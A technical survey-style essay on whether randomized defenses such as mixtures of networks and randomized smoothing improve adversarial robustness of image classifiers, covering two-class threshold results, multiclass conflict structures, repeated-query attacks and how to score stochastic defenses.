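Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, describe the classifiers that minimize adversarial risk. This risk is the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. The second term penalizes longer boundaries, especially where inputs are dense. As the distance an attack can move an input shrinks to zero, the optimal classifiers approach the most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs. Under mild conditions on the distribution,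 no part of their positive regions stays far from that classifier's positive region, or vice versa.

### Why the 2020 theorem does not contradict this

Pinot and colleagues proved that their game has no pure equilibrium and that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. Pydi and Jog attribute the difference to the penalty on the attacker, and a small calculation shows where the threshold argument fails.

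Suppose a mixture classifies an unaltered input correctly, the attacker can raise its error probability to 1/2, and each alteration carries a penalty of 0.2. The attacker then scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 against the mixture. Half of the threshold classifiers are vulnerable at this input, and the attacker scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 against each of those. The attacker scores 0 against the other half, so the average over the threshold classifiers is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the mixture.

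Because the attacker incurs the full penalty for only a 50% chance of causing an error, the mixture's score is below the average of the threshold classifiers' scores and can be below all of them. Without a penalty, the mixture's score and the average are both 0.5.

The 2020 theorem also requires classifiers that output the sign of a continuous function, while Pydi and Jog allow any measurable decision region. This difference matters much less, since the bell-curve game has a pure equilibrium once alterations carry no penalty, even though its classifiers have continuous scores.

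### Noise and randomized smoothing

Many randomized defenses add noise instead of drawing from a list of networks. The noise can go into the input, so that one network classifies a slightly different picture each time, or into the weights, so that the network itself changes slightly. Both kinds of defense are mixtures of infinitely many classifiers, and the threshold theorem covers them.

For noise in the weights, the threshold classifier is a vote over all the noisy networks. For noise in the input, it answers "positive" when at least a share t of the noisy copies of the input are classified as positive. With t = 1/2, this is randomized smoothing, which researchers use to guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of an input. The smoothed classifier is deterministic because the majority answer over all possible noise is fixed. In practice, implementations estimate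 that majority from a random sample of noisy copies, so the answer can vary between runs when the vote is close.

In the bell-curve example, the randomized classifier has its boundary at 0 and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input. The attacker still shifts inputs by 0.5 toward the other class, and the noise raises the adversarial risk from 30.9% to 36.2%. Each threshold classifier has a fixed cutoff on the line, and their risks average 36.2%. At t = 0.9 the cutoff is 1.28 and the risk is 41%. At t = 1/2 the cutoff is 0 and the risk is 30.9%, so this deterministic classifier does better than the noisy one.

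Noise can still help when a network misclassifies small regions of inputs that an attacker can target. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) explains why noise limits the attacker. If an alteration is small compared with the noise, adding noise to the altered input gives nearly the same distribution as adding it to the original. For Gaussian noise and an alteration half as long as the noise's standard deviation, the probability of any given answer can change by at most 20 percentage points.

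Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of the noisy copies of an input, and an attacker can raise that to at most 30%. A defense that classifies one noisy copy is wrong up to 30% of the time, while the smoothed classifier is never wrong on this input, because it takes the majority answer. If the attacker can raise the error to 60%, the smoothed classifier is always wrong and the one-copy defense is still right 40% of the time. With two classes, some voting threshold, not necessarily 1/2, makes the smoothed classifier do at least as well as the one-copy defense on average over all inputs.

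### Turning random draws into fixed ones

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a general procedure for removing the randomness from a robust classifier. They prove that the resulting deterministic classifier is as robust as the original and keeps any certified guarantee. They credit Levine and Feizi (2021) with doing this earlier for some cases.

Their reasons are partly practical, since the same input should always get the same label when a decision is important. They also expected that fixing the random draws could make a classifier harder to attack, and tested this on Random Projection Filters, a randomized defense that Dong and Xu proposed in 2023. The deterministic version was more robust against the attacks they tried.

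A counting argument shows why fixed draws can stand in for fresh ones. Suppose the defender draws n classifiers once, keeps them, and answers every input by majority vote. Consider a picture that the randomized classifier labels correctly at least 60% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the fixed vote gets that picture wrong with probability at most

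$$e^{-2n(0.1)^2}.$$

A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256^3072 possible pictures. With about 852,000 draws, the bound is so small that the expected number of failures across all possible pictures is below 1. Some fixed set of draws must therefore be right on every picture, including every altered one.

Running 852,000 networks to classify one photograph is impractical, though that is a worst-case count and a good vote may need fewer. Still, proving that a deterministic replacement exists is much easier than finding one that takes little compute to run.

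### The cost of running every member

The threshold theorem compares classifiers by their error, not by the computation they need, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag present mixtures as attractive precisely when computing power is limited. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex the threshold classifiers are than the base classifiers, and how to balance that complexity against risk.

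For classifiers that add random noise, the extra computation depends on how close the vote is. If 60% of all noisy copies would be classified as positive, a majority vote over 101 sampled copies comes out negative about 2% of the time. If the true share is 51%, the vote comes out negative about 42% of the time, and a reliable answer takes many more copies. Attackers have an incentive to push inputs toward such close votes.

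A vote over a few networks can often stop early. With three members and majority rule, the third runs only if the first two disagree. If they agree on 90% of inputs, the vote takes 2.1 network runs on average, which is still about twice as many as the mixture needs. The "either" rule can stop at the first "positive", but has to run every member before answering "negative". The defender must also find the right threshold, which means attacking each candidate vote separately.

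A mixture therefore saves computation for a two-class detector that has to run on weak hardware, if no single network of the same size is as robust. If the hardware can run all the members and adversarial risk is the only concern, the best vote does at least as well as the mixture. The strongest measured evidence for the saving comes from BARRE, which matched a voting ensemble with a quarter of the operations. But those tests used datasets with 10 and 100 classes, where the threshold theorem gives no reason to expect the vote to do better.

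## Three or more classes: where randomization can win outright

Suppose three equally likely inputs with different labels, A, B and C, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9ε, where ε is the attacker's budget in the Euclidean norm. The attacker can move any two of the inputs to the midpoint between them, which is 0.95ε from each. The attacker can't move all three to the same point, because even the center of the triangle is 1.10ε from every corner.

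A deterministic classifier must give a single label at the midpoint of A and B, so the attacker can fool it on at least one of those two inputs. The same holds for the other two pairs, which leaves at most one corner safe. Every deterministic classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3, and one that always answers A has exactly that risk. A randomized classifier can instead give two labels with probability 1/2 each at any point the attacker can reach from both of their corners, and elsewhere give the label of the only corner within reach. The attacker can raise this classifier's error to 1/2 but no higher, so its adversarial risk is 1/2.

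A fair coin toss between two classifiers that go around the triangle in opposite directions gives the same result. At the midpoints AB, BC and CA, f₁ outputs A, B and C, while f₂ outputs B, C and A. The attacker has to move the input at corner A toward C to fool f₁ and toward B to fool f₂. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but every input is a matching-pennies input, so the fair coin's risk is (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1/2. With two classes, some vote over the members would do at least as well as the coin toss, but here any rule that combines the two outputs into one fixed output is a deterministic classifier, so its risk is at least 2/3.

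No randomized classifier has a risk below 1/2 in this example. If the attacker sends half of each corner's inputs to each neighboring midpoint, two labels are equally common at every midpoint, and any answer there is wrong at least half the time.

### How close the inputs have to be

Randomizing helps only when the triangle's sides are longer than 1.73ε but no longer than 2ε. If they are longer than 2ε, the attacker cannot move any two inputs to the same point, so a deterministic classifier can have zero risk. If they are 1.73ε or shorter, the attacker can move all three inputs to the center. The probabilities of the three answers there add up to 1, so any classifier is right a third of the time on average, and the lowest possible risk is 2/3 with or without randomization.

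The benefit of randomizing also depends on how common each class is. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) works out the triangle for unequal probabilities. The best deterministic classifier always gives the most common label, and randomizing improves on it only if every class makes up less than half of the inputs. With shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the lowest risk is 0.6 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a randomized one. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.4 for both.

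More classes make the gain larger. In their 2025 paper on multiclass problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues place K equally likely inputs with K different labels equally far apart, which takes about K dimensions. If the attacker can move any two inputs to the same point but never three, a deterministic classifier is safe on at most one input, so its risk is at least 1 − 1/K, while the half-and-half classifier's risk is still 1/2. The table shows ten inputs at a distance of √2 from each other.

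| Budget | Most inputs that can meet | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 to 0.82 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 to 0.87 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.87 to 0.89 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 and above | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

### Conflicts as a packing problem

For any finite set of labeled inputs, Dai and colleagues record these clashes as conflict sets in a conflict hypergraph. A conflict set is a group of inputs with different labels that the attacker can move to the same point. In the triangle, the conflict sets are the three pairs and each input on its own.

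Let pᵢ be the probability of input i, and let qᵢ be the lowest probability of a correct answer that the attacker can force on it. At a place that several inputs can reach, the classifier's probabilities for their labels add up to at most 1, so the qᵢ of every conflict set add up to at most 1. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these limits belong to some classifier. At each place, it gives every class the largest qᵢ among the inputs of that class within reach, and assigns any leftover probability to an arbitrary class. The highest robust accuracy is therefore

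$$\max_q\sum_i p_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{for every conflict set } e,\qquad 0\le q_i\le 1.$$

A randomized classifier can give each qᵢ any value between 0 and 1, but a deterministic one is either safe on an input or not, so each of its qᵢ must be 0 or 1. Mathematicians call the whole-number problem set packing and the version that allows fractions fractional set packing. In the triangle, the best whole-number solution is (1, 0, 0) and the best fractional one is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

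The fractional problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently if there are not too many conflict sets. The whole-number problem is NP-hard in general.

The attacker faces a covering problem. It sorts the inputs into conflict sets, splitting an input's probability among several sets if necessary, and moves all the inputs in each set to one point. If a set takes probability w from each of its members, the classifier can get at most w of the set's total probability right, because the members all have different labels. In the triangle, the attacker uses the three pairs with w = 1/6 each, which limits accuracy to 1/2. If it could move all three inputs to the same point, a single set with w = 1/3 would limit accuracy to 1/3.

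This generalizes the pairing of positive and negative inputs in Pydi and Jog's formula for two classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, treat it as a transport problem that matches the distributions of all the classes at once. Solving the problem together with its dual gives the best robust classifier and the best attack. Their theory also covers continuous distributions, though Dai and colleagues point out that its computed bounds are approximate, while the linear program is exact for finite data. Both groups found the three-point example independently.

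### Why two classes are different

With two classes, every conflict links a positive input to a negative one. The conflict graph is therefore bipartite, meaning its points split into two sides with no links within a side. On bipartite graphs, the whole-number and fractional problems have the same value.

This follows from the threshold argument in the last section. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, we keep each positive input with qᵢ ≥ t and each negative input with qⱼ > 1 − t. No two kept inputs conflict, because the values of two conflicting inputs add up to at most 1. For some t, the total probability of the kept inputs is at least the randomized classifier's accuracy.

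A third class has no rule of its own. In the triangle, if A follows the rule for positive inputs and B follows the rule for negative ones, C has to share a rule with one of them. C and that input are then kept at the same values of t, although they conflict.

### A limit on the gain

Randomizing can never do better than halve the risk, however many classes there are. Take any randomized classifier and mark the inputs on which the attacker cannot push its accuracy down to 1/2 or below. No two marked inputs can be in conflict, because at their common place two different labels would each need a probability above 1/2. A deterministic classifier can therefore be safe on every marked input. On the unmarked inputs the randomized classifier errs at least half the time under attack, while the deterministic one at worst always errs. Hence

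$$R_{\text{randomized}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,R_{\text{deterministic}},$$

where both are the lowest achievable risks. The example with K classes comes close to this limit when K is large, since the two risks approach 1/2 and 1. If some deterministic classifier has a risk of 2%, though, randomizing can save at most one percentage point.

### Patterns that allow a gain

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference between the two lowest risks the randomization gap and prove that it is positive only if the conflicts contain at least one of three patterns:

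- **An uncovered clique.** Every two inputs in a group conflict, but the whole group has no common place. The triangle is the smallest case.
- **An odd hole.** Five, seven or another odd number of inputs form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbors and with no other member.
- **An odd anti-hole.** An odd number of inputs form a ring in which each conflicts with every member except its two neighbors.

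The smallest odd hole is a regular pentagon with sides of 1.9ε. An attacker can move neighboring inputs to the same point, but not inputs two steps apart, which are 3.07ε from each other. A deterministic classifier can be safe on at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is 3/5 if they are equally likely, while the half-and-half classifier again has a risk of 1/2. The pentagon needs only three labels, for example A, B, A, B, C around the ring. Two labels can't alternate around an odd ring, so the pattern never occurs with two classes. The difference in risk shrinks as the ring grows. It is 1/(2n) with n inputs, or about seven percentage points for a ring of seven.

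An anti-hole on five inputs is the same graph as a pentagon, so the smallest new case has seven. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give coordinates for one under the maximum norm. A deterministic classifier can be right under attack on at most two of the seven inputs. An attacker can move at most three of them to the same point, so a randomized classifier can be right on each with probability 1/3. If all seven are equally likely, the lowest adversarial risk is 5/7 for a deterministic classifier and 2/3 for a randomized one, a difference of just under five percentage points.

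If the inputs contain one of these patterns, some assignment of probabilities to the inputs makes the gap positive. Other assignments may leave no gap, as with the triangle whose shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Checking for the patterns takes polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no fast test can tell exactly which distributions have a gap.

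Uncovered cliques can't occur under the maximum norm, which most tests on CIFAR-10 use. If every two inputs in a group are within 2ε of each other, then for each pixel value, the group's minimum and maximum differ by at most 2ε, so their midpoint is within ε of every input's value. Setting every pixel value to its midpoint gives an image that the attacker can reach from every input in the group. Under this norm, only the two odd ring patterns can produce a gain.

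A large gain is still possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use a construction that Chung, Cleve and Dagum published in 1993. It starts from a ring of five inputs and repeatedly replaces the graph with six linked copies of itself. Each round multiplies the number of inputs by 6, but the largest conflict-free group grows at most fourfold. No three inputs all conflict with one another, so a randomized classifier can always keep an accuracy of at least 1/2. No deterministic classifier is safe on more than 27% of the 30 inputs after one round, or more than 12% of the 1,080 inputs after three.

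Any pattern of conflicts among n inputs can be produced in n dimensions under the maximum norm. The 1,080 inputs therefore need at most 1,080 dimensions, fewer than the 3,072 of a CIFAR image. This shows only that such data could exist, because the construction places every input to create the conflicts.

### Conflicts in real pictures

Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible risks for the training sets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the Euclidean norm. They did the same for artificial data made of three round clouds of 1,000 points each, with centers 5.2 apart. An attacker with a budget of 2.6 can move two of the centers to the same point, and one with a budget of 3.0 can move all three. With tight clouds, a simple deterministic classifier matched the best possible risk up to a budget of about 2.5 and fell behind after that, as the triangle example predicts.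 Dai and colleagues tried only two deterministic classifiers, so the comparison overstates the gain from randomizing if another does better.

Two pictures can conflict only if they are within 2ε of each other. In MNIST, the average distance from a picture to the nearest one with a different label ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0. In CIFAR-10, it ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. A common Euclidean budget ε for CIFAR-10 is 128/255, so two pictures must be within about 1.0 of each other to conflict.

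The usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255 hardly changes this. Pictures that conflict under it differ by at most 16/255 in each of their 3,072 values, so they are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance, less than half the average for deer. A few pairs could be much closer than average, but Dai and colleagues also put the lowest possible risk on CIFAR-10 at 0 for Euclidean budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. If that figure is exact, no two training pictures with different labels are within 4.0 of each other, and there are no conflicts at 8/255 either. The figure may be rounded, though, because they also give 0 for MNIST at a budget of 2.0 but report a risk of 0.45% at that budget for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone.

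For each budget, the table's second column gives the lowest risk that any classifier, randomized or not, can achieve on the full training set for those three digits. The last column is twice that risk, which by the halving limit is the highest the best deterministic classifier's risk could be.

| Euclidean budget | Lowest possible risk | Limit for the best deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|
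| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 3.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 51.7% |

At a budget of 2.0, randomizing can gain less than half a point. At 3.0, the upper limit on the gain is 11 points, but that doesn't show that randomizing gains anything.

To narrow the range for all ten classes, Dai and colleagues calculated a level of risk that at least one deterministic classifier can achieve. Their method draws inputs in random order and keeps each one that comes before every input it conflicts with. The kept inputs don't conflict with each other, and a formula gives the group's average size. At small budgets, the calculated risk is close to the lower limit for randomized classifiers, so they "do not expect much difference" between the two kinds. The calculated risk rises sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to their method becoming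 less precise as conflicts increase, so the results don't settle whether randomizing helps beyond these budgets.

Conflicts become numerous at large budgets. At a budget of 3.0, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million conflict sets of three pictures and 10 million of four. Adding these sets to the conflicting pairs did not change the computed lower limit. On the three-class problems, sets of three made a visible difference only when the risk exceeded about 0.4.

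A gain on CIFAR-10 is most likely among birds, deer and frogs. Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible risk for every pair of classes at a budget of 4.0, and the three pairs among these classes had some of the highest values. The triangle and the odd rings require three classes that all conflict with one another. The budget of 4.0, however, is eight times the common 128/255.

These calculations treat a training set as the whole distribution. More pictures can only add conflicts, and the estimates rise with the number of pictures. For the three digits at a budget of 3.0, the lowest risk was 8.8% with 1,000 pictures per class and 11.0% with the full training set. The true risk over all possible pictures could be higher still. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove their results only for finite distributions and leave the extension to continuous ones open.

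Current networks are far from these limits. The best CIFAR-10 network with a mathematical guarantee had a risk of 0.6 at a Euclidean budget of 1.0, where Dai and colleagues put the lowest possible risk at 0. Even on the training pictures from three CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training left the risk near 0.6 at a budget where the optimum was close to 0, and larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. BARRE's gains on CIFAR-10 therefore almost certainly don't come from the multiclass effect. At its budget of 8/255, the training pictures have few conflicts or none, so some deterministic function could classify nearly all of them correctly under attack. BARRE's mixtures beat single networks of the same size because those networks are far from that function.

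## Attackers who can try more than once

In the triangle example, the randomized classifier errs on half of all attacked inputs, while every deterministic classifier errs on at least two thirds. That comparison gives the attacker a single attempt per input, against a draw that the attacker can't see. If the attempt fails, the attacker may be able to send the same altered input again and get a fresh draw. If an alteration succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

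$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In the triangle, p is 1/2, so two attempts succeed with probability 3/4, and the randomized classifier does worse than one that always gives the same label. In the example with ten equally distant classes, where the risk was 0.5 for the randomized classifier and 0.9 for the deterministic one, the randomized classifier is still better after three attempts, when the attacker's chance of success is 0.88, but worse after four, when it is 0.94.

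| Success probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 88% |

Retrying doesn't help an attacker against a deterministic classifier. If the classifier's adversarial risk is 0.1, the attacker can fool it on only 10% of inputs. A mixture with the same risk may have an error probability of 0.1 on every input, in which case an attacker who tries each input 20 times will succeed at least once on 88% of inputs.

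With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds on every input where any member of the mixture is vulnerable, so the mixture is at best as robust as its weakest member. BARRE's two-member ResNet-18 mixture on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 50.51%, compared with 48.72% and 46.48% for its members. Against unlimited attempts, the mixture's robust accuracy is at most 46.48%, so the defender would do better with the stronger member alone.

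BAT loses its robustness much faster because its second network has almost none. Its robust accuracy is at most 45.2% against one attempt and at most 13.8% against five.

### Fixing the random seed

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients. The paper compares a randomized classifier with a version that resets the random seed before each query, so that every query uses the same random draw.

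If a randomized classifier is right on an input with probability 0.9, it is right 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With a fixed seed, the classifier is right every time or wrong every time, and a randomly chosen seed makes it right with probability 0.9. Lucas and colleagues say that the randomized classifier can therefore never do better than the fixed one. This is true on average over seeds or inputs, but not for each input, because the fixed classifier is always wrong on about one in ten such inputs.

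The argument also assumes that fixing the seed doesn't change the attacker's alteration. In matching pennies, if the defender fixes the draw and the attacker learns it, the error on the first attempt rises from 1/2 to 1. The comparison therefore favors fixed seeds only if knowing the seed doesn't help the attacker much.

Their first experiment used unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so it measured the errors that retrying alone produces. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, grouped the answers into majority votes of various sizes, and calculated how often each vote would be wrong. Randomized smoothing did worse than the fixed-seed version at every size, even with 100 copies per vote. If a vote is wrong 2% of the time, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a one-in-three chance of getting an error.

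Next they ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each vote used about five copies. The two versions were also nearly identical in robustness for a defense that adds noise and then shifts the picture toward what a trained model rates as likely. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures.

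| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same noise for every query | 67% |
| Two noise patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise for every query | 88% |

Cycling through three noise patterns gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, which isn't random. But with a single fixed noise pattern, the error nearly triples, from 12% to 33%, so for this defense the random draw matters on the first attempt. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports this, since two diffusion defenses lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew every random value in the process.

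With smoothing, however, knowing the noise patterns gives the attacker little to exploit, because a vote over many fixed patterns is close to the vote over all possible noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that a known seed still invalidates smoothing's mathematical guarantee, even though knowing it did not make their attacks more successful.

A defense is also easier to check when it always gives the same answer to the same picture. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each picture point by point and compared this search with PGD. On a deterministic defense that obscures its gradients, the search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92% in one run and all of them in ten runs.

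### Repeated queries as a source of information

An attacker without access to the gradients can also repeat queries to find a harmful alteration. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker sent each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests a similar attack on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attacker sees the class scores and averages up to ten answers at each of 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defense and 70% against two others. The paper proposes multiplying the scores by a random factor, which lowered the success rate by at least about 45% in its tests. Because a positive factor never changes which class has the highest score, this defense can only hide harmful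 alterations from the attacker, not remove them.

### What the defender can change

A defender can limit the number of attempts. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, discuss a limit of ten for settings such as logins, where the system blocks the attacker after that many attempts. They note that spam and phishing filters usually keep no record of attempts, so attackers can retry freely. The limit may also have to be very low. Suppose a mixture errs with probability 10% on every input and the best deterministic alternative has a risk of 30%. The attacker's chance of fooling the mixture at least once is 27% in three attempts and 34% in four, so the mixture is better only if the limit is three or fewer.

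Retries matter less if the attacker's gain grows with the number of successes. A spammer who sends 1,000 copies of a message to a filter with p = 0.1 gets about 100 through, as the one-attempt risk predicts. But an attacker who needs to get only one malicious file past the filter is practically certain to succeed in 1,000 tries.

Another defense against repeated attempts is to make the random choice once and keep it secret. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers against copying, takes this approach because "any defense that randomizes per query is invertible by repetition". It makes some of its random choices once per input from a fixed seed, so that repeated queries return the same answer. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer will get it every time.

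For adversarial examples, the benefit is smaller than it looks. Suppose two equally likely members are vulnerable to different alterations, and the attacker knows both and sees each answer.

| How the defender draws | Success by attempt 1 | By attempt 2 | By attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every query | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Once per exact input, attacker resends the same picture | 50% | 50% | 50% |
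| Once per exact input, attacker changes a pixel slightly each time | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Once for the whole deployment | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If the draw depends on the exact input, the attacker gets a new draw by making a harmless change to the picture. If the defender gives all similar pictures the same draw, a failed attempt reveals which member is in use, and the attacker switches to the alteration that fools that member. A single draw for the whole deployment is worse, because one attempt reveals which member will handle every later input.

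A penalty on each attempt helps the defender more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, success is worth 1 to the attacker, and each attempt carries a penalty of c. A failed attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one, so retrying is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, for an average net gain of 1 − c/p. At c = 0.2, the attacker gains 0.8 against a vulnerable fixed classifier and 0.6 against a mixture with p = 1/2, although the attacker eventually succeeds against both. If c is above 1/2, the attacker doesn't attack the mixture, as in the penalized game of Pinot and colleagues.

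### Random pre-processing

Retrying helps only if the attacker already has an alteration that works at least sometimes. Many defenses make such an alteration harder to find by transforming each picture at random before classifying it. The 2018 attacks on these defenses averaged gradients over many random transformations, and researchers came to regard that averaging as necessary.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attacks on five random defenses, including activation pruning and random resizing, without averaging over several draws at each step. With adjusted step sizes and numbers of steps, ordinary attacks that used one draw per step succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of pictures. Against resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. The random parts of the gradients largely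 cancel out over many small steps, so the attack still averages over draws.

Deliberately averaging over random draws helped the attack only when the defense was random enough. Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, trying to make the network give a specific wrong answer. With 1,000 gradient computations in both cases, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten draws per step and 34.8% when it used one.

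Strong randomness lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the defender usually retrains the network on randomly transformed pictures. The network then learns to give the same answer whatever the transformation, a property called invariance. If it is perfectly invariant, the transformation has no effect on its answer and so can't protect it from attack.

Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for two bell curves centered on 1 and −1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to each input. They measure robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, which differs from robust accuracy. The table gives both for an attack budget of 0.5 and a random number with standard deviation 1.

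| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier adapted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adapted, majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

As the classifier adapts, a smaller share of its correct answers survives attack, as the theorem states. But its robust accuracy rises, and the undefended classifier is at least as good as every defended version. The random shift seems to help only because it makes the classifier wrong on many inputs before any attack, and the share is calculated without those inputs. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the observed robustness to errors that the defense introduces.

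The same pattern appeared on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a defense that applies up to six random transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on unaltered pictures above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

The trade-off doesn't rule out mixtures whose members all classify unaltered pictures correctly but are vulnerable to different alterations. Gao and colleagues recommend looking for randomness of this kind, which affects only attacked inputs. They also accept that random pre-processing hinders attackers who can make only a few queries.

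### Scoring a classifier whose answers vary

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) restrict RobustBench to classifiers with a "fully deterministic forward pass", except for defenses with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. They argue that averaging over random draws doesn't always make an attack strong enough, and that robust accuracy needs a different definition if a classifier's answers vary between runs. They promise to lift the restriction once a reliable standard test exists.

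Researchers who test diffusion defenses have no agreed definition either. In 2025, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* called the treatment of randomness "a subject of debate". Suppose a defense misclassifies an altered picture in 30% of draws.

| Scoring rule | Score for this picture |
|---|---|
| One fresh draw | Correct with probability 70% |
| Majority of very many draws | Correct |
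| Correct only if ten draws in a row are correct | Correct with probability 3% |

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, average the network's scores over many draws, which is close to the majority rule. *Stochastic Security* (2020) called this the only fair test. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.69% for one diffusion defense with a single draw and 42.75% with 50. Both are far below the 70.64% reported in the paper that proposed the defense. Averaging raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered it under attack, because most draws were already wrong on many attacked pictures and averaging made those errors certain.

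Du and colleagues also warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as one draw fails during the search. If each of 100 steps tests a new draw and each draw has a 2% chance of failing, the search has an 87% chance of recording a success, even though the defense is right 98% of the time.

That objection is sound if the attacker gets one attempt, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts does succeed 87% of the time. Kassis and colleagues therefore require every draw to be correct, and under this rule the robust accuracy of diffusion defenses fell below 17.19%. They also call a one-draw test statistically invalid. One draw reveals little about a single picture, but over thousands of pictures the test fairly estimates the one-attempt error under the attack being tested. Their stronger objection is that one draw can't show what happens when the attacker retries. In a small 2025 test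 of a weakened diffusion defense, *Keep It Real* estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

Kassis and colleagues propose classifying several purified copies of an image and taking the majority label, which makes each attempt less likely to succeed. The vote restored part of the robustness, but they then defeated it too, using alterations that change neighboring pixels together.

Mixtures with few members are easier to score because an evaluator can run every member on the altered picture and add up the probabilities of those that misclassify it. The evaluator can then use that total to calculate the attacker's success rate for any number of attempts. The robust accuracies reported for BAT and BARRE are all for a single attempt.
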